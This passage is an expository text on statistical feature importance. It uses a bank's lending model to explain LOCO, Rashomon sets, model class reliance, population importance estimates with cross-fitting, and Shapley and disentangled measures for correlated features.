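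The usual formula for the variance of such an average is $s^2/B$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the differences across the $B$ rounds. The formula assumes independent rounds, but these are far from independent because their training sets overlap. If each training set holds 90% of the borrowers, two of them share on average 90% of their cases. If the bank's files happen to contain an unusual batch of borrowers, nearly every round will be off in the same direction, and the variation between rounds won't reflect that error. Running a thousand splits would also bring the calculated variance almost to zero, even though the bank had learned nothing new about borrowers.

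Nadeau and Bengio published a correction in 2003, which adds a term for the overlap:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \Big(\frac{1}{B} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2$$

Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation to use 25 rounds with 90% of the cases in training. With that set-up, the factor in front of $s^2$ rises from 0.04 to 0.15, which makes the interval almost twice as wide. The factor never falls below 0.11, however many rounds the bank adds.

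The correction is approximate because it relies on a rough guess at how strongly the rounds correlate. Burk and colleagues apply it to LOCO in their software but note that researchers have not specifically examined how well it works there. An analyst who tests many features at once must also adjust for the number of tests, or some useless features will pass the test by chance.

### Two models instead of one

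Fisher and colleagues, who call this comparison algorithm reliance, object that it involves two models and so measures the reliance of neither.

Suppose the bank records a branch code that carries exactly the same information as postcode, and the current model uses only postcode. If the bank refits the model without postcode, the new model uses the branch code instead and predicts just as well. LOCO is therefore zero, even though the current model relies heavily on postcode. The score reflects how well the learner can substitute for postcode, not how much either model relies on it.

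The manager can accept this, because a substitute would let the bank stop paying for the data. The objection matters when someone presents a LOCO of zero as evidence that the model now in use ignores postcode. An auditor who relied on that evidence would be judging the bank by a model refitted without postcode, which the bank does not run.

Refitting also shows only the models that one learner happens to return. Many others may predict equally well and use the features quite differently.

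### The range of reliance among good models

Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. To study it, Fisher and colleagues fix a model class $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

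$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\}$$

The reference could be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart in an emergency room, or a model the analyst fitted to a separate part of the data. It doesn't have to be the best model in the class, because a weaker reference makes the set larger, so it still includes every model within $\epsilon$ of the best one.

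*Model class reliance* is the range of model reliance within that set:

$$MCR_-(\epsilon) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(f), \qquad MCR_+(\epsilon) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(f)$$

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. Fisher and colleagues conclude that an analyst can then discard it with little loss of accuracy, whatever modelling decisions come later. If the lower end is high, every good model relies on the feature substantially, and errors in recording it will make whichever model the bank picks less accurate. If the range is wide, accuracy alone does not determine how much to rely on the feature. A bank that would rather not use postcode may then be able to choose an accurate model that barely relies on it.

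To conclude that the bank can discard postcode, only the lower end of the range needs to be low. For any good model $f$, the switched loss is an average over postcodes drawn from the population, where each postcode contributes the loss that $f$ would have if it treated every borrower as living there. At least one postcode must give a loss no higher than this average. Fixing the input at that postcode for every borrower produces a model that ignores postcode and has a loss of at most $MR(f) \times e_{\text{orig}}(f)$. So if some good model has a reliance of 1.02, the bank can drop postcode and have a loss at most 2% higher than that model's. This assumes that the simplified model is itself in the class, which holds for linear models with an intercept and for decision trees.

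Conversely, if the lower end is above 1, the Rashomon set contains no model that ignores postcode, because such a model has a reliance of exactly 1. Every model in the class that lacks postcode therefore has a loss more than $\epsilon$ above the reference. The lower end thus helps show whether other features can replace postcode, much as refitting does. The upper end shows how heavily someone else's equally good model might use postcode, which refitting does not reveal.

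### A ring around a cluster

Fisher and colleagues simulated two groups of points in a plane to compare these measures. One group forms a cluster around the origin, with a standard deviation of one third in each direction. The other group forms a ring, with points scattered by the same amount around locations spread evenly along a circle of radius 1. The task is to predict which group a point belongs to from its two coordinates, $X_1$ and $X_2$.

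The class consisted of polynomials of degree three with a cap on the size of the coefficients. The researchers fitted the reference model to 300 points and measured everything on another 300. They used the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The reference model had a reliance of 3.47 on $X_1$, so scrambling that coordinate more than tripled its loss.

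They then refitted the model without $X_1$. Points at the far left and right of the ring have about the same height as the cluster, so no model that uses only $X_2$ can separate the ring from the cluster. The refitted model's reliance on $X_1$ was necessarily 1, which means no reliance. Algorithm reliance compares the loss of the original model, which relies strongly on $X_1$, with the loss of the refitted model, which must misclassify part of the ring.

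To find the range of reliance, they searched among polynomials whose test loss exceeded the reference model's by no more than about 10%. The good models they display each enclose the cluster in an oval of a different shape. Some depend more on $X_1$ than others, but even the least reliant one has a closed oval as its boundary, which no model could produce from a single coordinate. All the models in this comparison predict well, which is the main advantage of model class reliance over refitting. The drawback is that it does not give the loss of the best model without $X_1$, which a person deciding whether to collect $X_1$ would want to know.

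### Estimating the range from data

In practice, the analyst replaces expected losses with average losses in a sample, and searches for the highest and lowest estimated reliance among models that do well in that sample. A model that belongs in the set may be left out because its sample loss happens to be high, and the estimated reliance of the extreme models may be inaccurate.

Fisher and colleagues bound both errors. They first enlarge the tolerance to

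$$\epsilon_{\text{out}} = \epsilon + 2B_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest possible difference in loss between a model and the reference on a single case. The enlarged set then contains the truly most reliant good model with high probability. A second term, $Q_{\text{out}}$, allows for the error in estimating that model's reliance. Writing $\widehat{MCR}_+$ for the upper end found in the sample, the result is

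$$P\big(MCR_+(\epsilon) > \widehat{MCR}_+(\epsilon_{\text{out}}) + Q_{\text{out}}\big) \le \delta$$

and a matching bound holds for the lower end. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the features and outcome are distributed, and no limit on the complexity of the class. It requires only bounded losses and a complete search.

This generality makes the intervals wide, and Fisher and colleagues describe them as impractically large. For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and a flexible model is wrong for 20% of borrowers. The formula for $Q_{\text{out}}$ also requires a lower bound on the models' average loss, and Fisher and colleagues suggest half of the flexible model's error rate, which is 0.1 here. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 borrowers, the tolerance grows by 0.09, nearly half of the flexible model's error rate, and $Q_{\text{out}}$ adds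 3.75 to the upper end of the interval. With 100,000 borrowers, $Q_{\text{out}}$ is still 0.53, which is enough to turn a finding of no reliance into one of moderate reliance.

They therefore use the theory only to justify the ends of the estimated range as single-number estimates. A companion bound, which does require a limit on the complexity of the class, shows that the estimated range is not much too wide either, and the corrections in both bounds vanish as the sample grows. For intervals they use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the range in each one. In their simulations with linear models, at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the true range in every scenario.

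### Which classes an analyst can search

The definition covers any class, but finding the two ends means optimising over all of its good models. Fisher and colleagues do this through a series of simpler problems. For the lower end they look for the model that minimises

$$\gamma\, \hat e_{\text{orig}}(f) + \hat e_{\text{switch}}(f)$$

and adjust $\gamma$ until the bound on reliance is as tight as possible. With $\gamma$ at or above zero, this amounts to ordinary model fitting on an enlarged data set that contains the real records and the switched ones, with different weights. Software that can fit the model can usually solve it.

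The upper end is harder to find because the search must favor models that predict badly on the switched records but well on the real ones. The switched loss then has a negative weight, so the problem may have many local optima.

| Model class and loss | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models, with or without a cap on the coefficients, squared error | easy | easy |
| Kernel regression, squared error | moderate | moderate |
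| Classes in which an irrelevant feature cannot improve predictions | moderate | possibly intractable |
| Other classes with a loss that is convex in the parameters | possibly intractable | possibly intractable |

Kernel regression fits a flexible curve using each case's similarity to a list of reference cases. Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem, because even the best-fitting network is hard to identify with certainty. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* credits Smith and colleagues with a method for random forests.

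An analyst who cannot search the whole class can still find part of the range from a few accurate models. If two such models have reliances of 1.1 and 2.5, the range runs at least from 1.1 to 2.5, but it may extend further. Showing that the upper end is low therefore requires a complete search or a proven limit, while one accurate model with low reliance is enough to refute a claim that the lower end is high.

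### Trade-offs between features

A separate range for each feature does not show which combinations of reliance are possible. If reliance on postcode and reliance on income can each run from 1 to 3, the ranges do not show whether any good model has both at 1. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) record each good model's reliance on all features at once. Each model becomes a point with one coordinate per feature, and the points together form the *variable importance cloud*. They plot the cloud two features at a time, because a cloud with many dimensions cannot be viewed directly.

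If the plot slopes downwards, good models rely on one feature or the other, which is common when the two are correlated. If it slopes upwards, good models rely on one feature only when they also use the other.

A small example shows how strong such trade-offs can be. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, where the features and the noise each have variance 1 and the features have a correlation of 0.9. Reliance here is the switched loss minus the ordinary loss.

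| Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Expected loss | Reliance on $X_1$ | Reliance on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 4.35 |

By choosing a model with 5% more loss, an analyst can make either feature look eight times as important as the other, even though the two play identical roles in the process that generated the data. If the features were independent, the same shift in weights would raise the loss by 50%.

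The example also shows that the upper end of the range can be infinite. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies, adding $c(x_1 - x_2)$ to a good model changes no predictions on real cases, whatever the value of $c$. The switched loss grows with $c^2$, so the upper end has no limit among unrestricted linear models. The search for the most reliant model then leads to models that make extreme predictions on impossible records. A cap on the coefficients keeps the upper end finite, but its value then depends partly on the cap. Fisher and colleagues also define the range for conditional reliance, which shrinks to the single value 1 for exact copies.

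### From a range to a distribution

The range can also vary widely from one sample to the next. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 observations in an artificial benchmark called Monk 3 and computed the Rashomon set of decision trees for each sample. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, reliance on the second feature, measured as a difference, ran from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not need the feature. In another, equally valid sample, it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, which would lead researchers to conclude that the feature is essential.

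A range also leaves open whether most good models sit near one end. Donnelly and colleagues replace it with a distribution. For each bootstrap sample $D_b$, they find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ and compute the share of its models whose importance $\phi_j$ for feature $j$ is at most $k$. The *Rashomon importance distribution* averages these shares over the samples:

$$RID_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\left[\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f, D_b) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right]$$

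If the value at $k = 0.05$ is 0.9, then on average across samples, the feature's importance is at most 0.05 in 90% of the good models. The analyst can read off a median or an interval, and can use almost any score for $\phi_j$, including permutation importance and conditional reliance. A model contributes in every sample where it is good, so one that is good only in a single unusual sample has little influence.

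This clearly improves stability, but the distribution can look more like a statement of probability than it is. It gives equal weight to every good model within a sample, though we have no reason to think those models are equally likely. If a class contains a thousand slightly different trees that use postcode and only ten that use income instead, postcode will dominate the distribution even if both groups predict equally well. For classes with continuous parameters, the method measures the volume of good models instead of counting them, usually in the space of coefficients. Changing a feature's units stretches that space in one direction. If the rule admits all the linear models within the tolerance, this doesn't affect the distribution, because every volume changes by the same factor. But a nonlinear change, such as measuring a coefficient by its logarithm, does alter the distribution.

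### Listing every good model

Until recently, analysts could seldom inspect a whole Rashomon set. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* reported in 2023 that software to compute and store the full set for a nonlinear class had appeared only within the previous year. The program, TreeFARMS, does this for sparse decision trees, which are small trees fitted with a penalty for each leaf. Even with ten yes-or-no features and a depth of four, the set can contain more than $10^{12}$ trees.

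TreeFARMS lists the good trees in no particular order, and the user must choose the tolerance in advance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that lists them from best to worst. It first finds the best tree, then builds each further tree by combining the next-best subtrees on the left and right of a split. A user can stop after any number of trees and be sure of having the best ones. The method was up to a hundred times as fast as TreeFARMS, but it still requires yes-or-no features.

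Arslan and colleagues used it to test how many trees an importance ranking needs. Their score combines the two meanings of importance for a class. They remove a feature, list the best trees again, and measure how much the losses rise across the whole list. This is LOCO applied to a set of models instead of a single pair. They compared rankings from the single best tree and from the best 100 trees with a ranking from the best 10,000, using 20 bootstrap samples of each of 29 data sets.

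| Agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features: Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 data sets |
| Full ranking: Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 data sets | 17 of 29 data sets |

The Jaccard index divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67, so 0.8 is a strict standard. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the order of every pair of features in two rankings, and a value of 0.7 means about 85% of the pairs are in the same order.

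Arslan and colleagues conclude that importance is relatively stable with 100 trees. Their figures support this for the top five features, but less so for full rankings, which miss the standard on 12 of the 29 data sets even with 100 trees. The single best tree reproduces the full ranking to that standard on only five data sets. Much of a complete ranking based on one optimal tree would therefore change if the next few thousand trees were included. The test measures agreement between short and long lists of trees, but not how much individual trees within a list differ in their reliance on a feature.

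*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) extends complete listing to sparse linear and logistic regressions, which may use at most $k$ features. The program searches a tree of feature subsets. For each branch, it computes a lower bound on the loss of the models in that branch, and it discards the branch only if this bound exceeds the best known loss by more than the tolerance. The list is therefore provably complete when the search ends. If too many subsets fall within the tolerance to store, the user can request the best $N$ instead.

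The list contains subsets of features, each with its best-fitting coefficients, so it is well suited to checking whether other features can replace a given one. If postcode appears in every near-optimal subset, no model of that size can omit it and stay within the chosen tolerance. If it appears in half of them, the other half show which features could replace it. The list is less suited to finding the full range of reliance. In the example with two correlated features, the model with weights 1.5 and 0.5 uses the same subset as the model with weights 0.5 and 1.5, so the list would include only the version with equal weights.

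### How the class and the tolerance change the answer

Every measure in this section depends on the chosen class of models. Take the earlier example in which the outcome is the product of two independent features, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise. $W$ has no covariance with the outcome or with any other feature, so every linear model, good or bad, has a reliance on $W$ of exactly 1. The range is therefore a single point, and refitting a linear model without $W$ does not increase its error. But if the class allows products of features, removing $W$ eliminates all predictive power. A narrow range shows that the models in the class rely on a feature to a similar degree, which may be because none of them can represent how the outcome depends on it.

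Adding models to a class can widen or narrow the range. If the reference and tolerance are fixed, enlarging the class can add good models but can't remove any, so the range stays the same or grows. But many analysts use the best model in the class as the reference. If the larger class contains a much better model, models that used to count as good drop out, and the range can narrow.

The effect of the tolerance is easiest to see in linear models with uncorrelated features, where Dong and Rudin show that the cloud is an ellipsoid. Let $L^*$ be the lowest expected loss in the class and let the tolerance be a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. The reliance of good models on feature $j$, as a difference, then lies within

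$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j) \pm 2|\beta_j|\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\,\epsilon L^*}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the best model's coefficient. For a feature with variance 1 and coefficient 1, and a lowest loss of 1, the best model's reliance is 2. A tolerance of 1% gives a range from 1.8 to 2.2, and a tolerance of 25% gives a range from 1 to 3. Because of the square root, even small tolerances matter.

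Tolerances are also hard to compare across papers. Fisher and colleagues add a fixed amount to the reference model's loss, which in their circle example was 10% of a cross-validated loss. Dong and Rudin multiply the best loss by $1 + \epsilon$. Arslan and colleagues do the same, but their loss includes the penalty for leaves. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, subtract a percentage from the best performance score. If the best model is right 88% of the time, a 5% tolerance on accuracy admits models that are right 83.6% of the time. Those models make 37% more errors than the best one, so a 5% tolerance on the error rate would exclude them.

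Woźnica and colleagues studied the effects of both choices in AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically train many models and recommend the best. For each of 28 data sets, they took the models that performed within a given tolerance of the best one and found the feature that the most models ranked near the top. Their disagreement score is the share of models that did not rank that feature near the top. Disagreement grew with the tolerance in both programs. For AutoGluon, the median score was close to zero at small tolerances and grew slowly. For H2O, it was higher at every tolerance, although the best models of the two programs discriminated between the classes almost equally well, with average areas under the ROC curve of 0.856 and 0.852.

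Woźnica and colleagues attribute the gap to how the programs build models, and warn that H2O's users are more exposed to *x-hacking*, which means picking a model for its explanation. Part of the gap may instead come from how they ran the comparison. They measured importance by permutation in AutoGluon, but used the network's weights for H2O's neural networks. These networks made up 12% of H2O's good models at the smallest tolerance and 30% at a tolerance of 15%. H2O also had a limit of 20 models per run. A score of zero is less reassuring than they suggest, because it shows that all the good models agree on one feature, such as income, but they could still disagree about another, such as postcode.

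No rule determines the right tolerance, but the analyst does not have to choose just one. Fisher and colleagues' procedure bounds reliance for every tolerance at once, so the analyst can plot the range of reliance against the loss. The manager can then find the tolerance at which the lower end of the range first reaches 1. That tolerance is the extra loss, relative to the reference, of the best model in the class that does not rely on postcode, and the manager can weigh it against the price of the data.

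## How much does a feature matter in the population, whatever the model?

The researcher who studies lending wants to know whether postcode adds information about default beyond income and debt. The bank's models may all predict poorly, so studying them cannot answer this question. Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the best possible predictor with the best possible predictor that ignores the feature.

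### The loss of predictiveness

Let $V(f, P)$ measure how well a function $f$ predicts in the population $P$, with higher values for better prediction. The oracle $f_0$ has the highest value of all functions, and $f_{0,-j}$ has the highest value among functions that ignore feature $j$. Population importance is the difference:

$$\psi_j = V(f_0, P) - V(f_{0,-j}, P)$$

This importance is never negative, because $f_0$ is the best of all functions, including those that ignore the feature. The same definition works for a group of features. The functions can take any form, so the result does not depend on choosing a type of model, such as linear models or trees.

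A feature's importance does depend on the choice of $V$. Williamson and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome from two independent features. The weaker feature had an importance of 0.136 for accuracy and 0.105 for the area under the ROC curve, and the stronger one had 0.236 and 0.221. Measures can disagree much more than this. Suppose that among borrowers with the same income and debt, the default rate ranges from 2% in some postcodes to 20% in others, and that no borrower's risk of default exceeds one half. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is then "repays" for every borrower, with or without the postcode, so postcode has no importance for accuracy. It does have importance under squared error, because knowing the postcode brings the predicted risk closer to the true risk.

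### What the definition becomes under squared error

Under squared error, $f_0(X)$ is the average outcome given all the features and $f_{0,-j}(X_{-j})$ is the average outcome given all but feature $j$. Importance is the rise in expected loss:

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f_{0,-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f_0(X))^2\big]$$

To simplify this, split the error of the reduced predictor into two parts:

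$$Y - f_{0,-j} = (Y - f_0) + (f_0 - f_{0,-j})$$

After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because the oracle's errors $Y - f_0$ average zero at every value of $X$, while $f_0 - f_{0,-j}$ depends only on $X$. What remains of the difference is $\mathbb{E}[(f_0 - f_{0,-j})^2]$. Now $f_{0,-j}$ is itself the average of $f_0(X)$ over all cases with the same values of the other features, and the mean squared distance from an average is a variance. So

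$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_0(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

For the bank, this means taking all borrowers with a given income and debt, finding the variance of their true default risk across postcodes, and averaging that variance over all incomes and debts. Dividing this average by the variance of $Y$ gives the fall in $R^2$. The average before division is also known as the total Sobol index.

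In an earlier example, the outcome was $ZW$ plus noise, and $Q$ was a proxy for $Z$ with correlation 0.8. Given $W$ and $Q$, $ZW$ has variance $W^2(1 - 0.8^2)$. Since $W^2$ averages 1, the formula gives an importance of 0.36 for $Z$, which is the figure in that example.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that $\psi_j$ is zero exactly when $f_0(X) = f_{0,-j}(X_{-j})$ with probability one. This means that the average outcome does not change with feature $j$ once the other features are fixed. The spread of the outcome may still change, so a feature that only separates steady borrowers from erratic ones with the same average loss has zero importance. With a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the spread cannot change if the average stays the same, because the probability of default determines the whole distribution. If postcode has zero importance for default,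 the two are therefore *conditionally independent* given the other features, so among borrowers with the same income and debt, postcode does not help predict who will default.

### Estimating it from data

Nobody knows the oracle, so the analyst replaces it with flexible learners. Under squared error, the procedure of Williamson and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Cut the data at random into equal parts, say five.
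2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train a learner with every feature to get $\hat f$, and again without feature $j$ to get $\hat f_{-j}$.
3. For each case in the part set aside, record the difference in loss, $d_i = (y_i - \hat f_{-j}(x_i))^2 - (y_i - \hat f(x_i))^2$.
4. Repeat until every part has been the one set aside, and average all $n$ differences.

The average is the estimate $\hat\psi_j$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, the 95% interval is

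$$\hat\psi_j \pm 1.96\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a given learner, this is nearly the same computation as LOCO. But the interval is meant to cover the feature's importance under the oracle, so it is valid only if the learner comes close enough to the oracle.

The required closeness follows from the fact that the oracle minimises the loss. Under squared error, the expected loss of any function $f$ exceeds that of the oracle $f_0$ by exactly $\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - f_0(X))^2]$, the mean squared miss. Sampling error in the average loss shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. If the typical miss shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible relative to the sampling error in large samples. With 10,000 cases, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Zhao and Williamson state the condition for both learners, with and without the feature.

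Flexible methods can meet this rate when the true relationship is smooth or simple enough. A linear model of a curved relationship cannot, because its error never shrinks to zero, and more data only narrows the interval around a wrong number. Williamson and colleagues therefore use the Super Learner, which combines several learners with weights chosen by cross-validation. Accuracy also requires that few cases have a true probability close to one half, where a tiny error flips the prediction.

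Rotating the parts, called *cross-fitting*, ensures that no function is tested on cases it was trained on. Flexible learners partly memorise their training cases, and without cross-fitting the theory holds only for learners of limited complexity. Williamson and colleagues checked this on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sizes up to 4,000 cases. As the samples grew, the coverage of intervals from random forests and the Super Learner rose to 95% with five-part cross-fitting, but not without cross-fitting.

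Training another neural network for every feature is slow. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, avoid most of this retraining. They train the full network once, then approximate the network without the feature by a penalised logistic regression on a linearised version of the full network. An earlier method of this kind had an error of the same order as the sampling error, which is too large to ignore. Singh and colleagues prove that the error of their method shrinks faster than the sampling error.

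### When the importance may be zero

The interval is not valid when the true importance is zero, the value that researchers most often want to test. If postcode adds nothing, $f_0$ and $f_{0,-j}$ are the same function, and perfect learners would make every $d_i$ zero. With real learners, the $d_i$ contain only learning error, whose distribution is generally unknown. Depending on the learners, a test based on the $d_i$ may reject far too often or almost never.

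Williamson and colleagues solve this with *sample splitting*. They use one half of the cases to measure the loss with the feature and the other half to measure the loss without it. Even if the two losses are equal in the population, their estimates now vary independently, and the difference is approximately normal in large samples. Its variance is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{n_1} + \frac{\eta_{-j}^2}{n_2}$$

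where $\eta^2$ and $\eta_{-j}^2$ are the variances of the individual losses with and without the feature, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the halves. The test rejects at the 5% level if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The analyst can also test whether importance exceeds some threshold $\beta$, since a large enough sample will make even a trivial importance statistically significant.

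Splitting makes the estimate much less precise, because the two losses share most of their noise, and subtracting them case by case cancels it. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the feature's importance is 0.05, everything is normally distributed and the learners are perfect. With 1,000 cases, the paired differences have a standard error of about 0.014, which puts the importance 3.5 standard errors above zero. After splitting, the standard error is 0.092, and the importance is only about half a standard error above zero. The analyst would need about forty times as many cases to regain the lost precision.

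Williamson and colleagues say a more powerful test is an important unresolved need. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proposes a correction to the variance and a rank-based Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon test controls false positives exactly at any sample size if the analyst knows how the feature is distributed given the other features.

Research on why a treatment works better for some people than for others faces the same difficulty. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs a confidence set that contains zero exactly when a separate test fails to reject zero importance. According to *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), splitting the data can introduce a bias here, because errors in the estimated treatment probabilities no longer cancel between the halves. Ordinary prediction avoids this bias because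 each of its two losses is already at its own minimum, so no errors need to cancel.

### Two near-copies, both unimportant

Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, where each feature has variance 1. If their correlation is 0.99, dropping either one raises the loss by only 0.02, although together they contribute 3.98 to the variance of $Y$. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this *correlation distortion*. They concede that the low score is technically correct, because the other feature can replace the dropped one, but they expect users to conclude from it that the outcome does not depend on the feature.

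As with LOCO, the simplest remedy is to drop the features as a group. Williamson and colleagues recommend forming groups from background knowledge, and warn that keeping the intervals valid takes more work if the analyst forms the groups by clustering the same data. When the analyst needs a score for each feature, there are several alternatives, and each measures something different. The table gives their values for a correlation of 0.9, for the outcome above and for an outcome that is $X_1$ plus noise.

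| Measure | $Y = X_1 + X_2$ + noise: either feature | $Y = X_1$ + noise: $X_1$ | $Y = X_1$ + noise: $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the feature is dropped | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The feature used alone | 3.61 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Shapley average | 1.90 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Disentangled importance | 1.90 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Loss when dropped, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Importance alone* compares the best prediction from one feature with the best constant prediction. It suits someone who can measure only one feature. The scores of correlated features overlap, so in the first column they sum to 7.22 although the features together explain only 3.80. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend this measure for screening variables and for finding substitutes when the full set is unavailable.

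The *Shapley population variable importance measure*, or SPVIM, averages the gain from adding feature $j$ to each subset $s$ of the other $p - 1$ features:

$$\psi_j^{\text{Shap}} = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|s|}^{-1}\big\{V(f_{0,s\cup j}, P) - V(f_{0,s}, P)\big\}$$

Here $f_{0,s}$ is the best predictor that uses only the features in $s$. With two features, the score is the average of the values in the first two rows of the table. The scores of all features sum to what they explain together, and identical features get the same score. Williamson and Feng conclude that the measure clearly addresses the issue of correlated features.

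Twenty features have over a million subsets, and each subset needs its own prediction function. Williamson and Feng show that a random sample of subsets is enough if the number sampled grows in proportion to the number of cases. They make each very small or very large subset more likely to be drawn than each medium-sized one, so subsets repeat and there are far fewer distinct models than draws. A weighted least squares regression then estimates all the scores. The confidence interval accounts for the error from sampling both subsets and cases. In predicting deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar scores, as they should if the scores describe the population.

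Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that averaging over subsets solves the problem. If $X_1$ is one of fifty identical features, each receives only 2% of the credit, so an analyst can still overlook $X_1$. They also object that most subsets give poor predictors that nobody would use, and that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas the loss from dropping a feature has one.

Another of their objections is weaker. They object that $X_1$ gets a large Shapley value when all the features are exact copies and the formula for the outcome contains every feature except $X_1$. But an equivalent formula could use $X_1$ and leave out any of the others. These formulas give the same outcomes throughout the population, so equal scores are correct.

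Their own proposal divides the loss from dropping a feature by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient, however correlated the features are, as the last row of the table shows. It does not measure how much worse the manager's predictions would be without the feature, and when features are near-copies, it divides one very small number by another. They also consider computing importance as if the features were independent, but this depends on predictions in regions with little or no data. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the rescaled loss as the simplest and most reliable option.

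*Disentangled importance*, introduced by Du and colleagues, first converts the features into new variables that are independent of each other. It then computes the importance of each new variable, where correlation is no longer an issue, and passes this importance back to the original features according to how strongly each one responds to the new variable. In a linear model with normal features of variance 1, the conversion uses the symmetric square root of the correlation matrix $\Sigma$:

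$$c_j^2 = \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\beta\big)_j^2, \qquad v_l = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2\, c_j^2$$

where $\beta$ holds the coefficients, $c_j^2$ is the importance of new variable $j$ and $v_l$ is the score of feature $l$. The scores $v_l$ sum to the variance that the features explain. With two features, they equal the Shapley averages, which is why the table shows the same numbers twice.

The general method needs no refitting for each feature, but its result depends on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. In an example from Du and colleagues, two features are exact copies and one new variable carries their whole signal. Each copy receives the full variance of that signal, so the scores sum to twice what the features explain. Under the formula above, each feature's score instead approaches half of that variance as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues accept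 this dependence and advise analysts to fix the construction in advance and report it. They also warn that a high score does not make a feature indispensable. The method shows which measurements carry the signal and is not meant for choosing which to keep.

### A minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, do not try to settle what importance is. They propose one condition that every measure should meet:

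$$\psi_j = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are independent given } X_{-j}$$

A feature with no exclusive information gets a score of zero, and any other feature gets a score above zero. This condition doesn't specify how to divide credit among the features with positive scores. It gives importance measures the same null hypothesis as *variable selection*, the search for the smallest set of features that carries all the information about the outcome. Analysts can therefore use existing tests to control false discoveries. To make the smallest set unique, Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

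Shapley averages fail the condition. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.6 and an outcome that depended on only one of them, the other still received a positive score. Likewise, in the table, $X_2$ adds nothing to $X_1$ but receives 0.405. Importance alone and disentangled importance fail for the same reason. This is a serious fault for someone choosing which measurements to buy, but crediting such features is the purpose of the measure for someone asking which measurements reflect the signal, and the axiom should not be required in that case.

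If the noise is independent of the features or the outcome is yes-or-no, dropping a feature raises the lowest achievable squared error whenever that feature adds information about the outcome beyond the other features. Without such an assumption, this measure misses features that affect only the spread of the outcome. Measuring the loss in accuracy instead can miss relevant features even for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, if no borrower's default risk exceeds one half, predicting that nobody defaults is the most accurate rule with or without the feature, so dropping it doesn't reduce accuracy.

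Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that free permutation also passes if the analyst permutes the inputs of the oracle instead of a fitted model. The oracle is a conditional mean, which does not vary with a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature changes no predictions. SAGE divides a model's accuracy among its features by Shapley values. It passes for the same reason when it uses the marginal rule for missing features. Conditional SAGE fails because it estimates the ordinary Shapley average.

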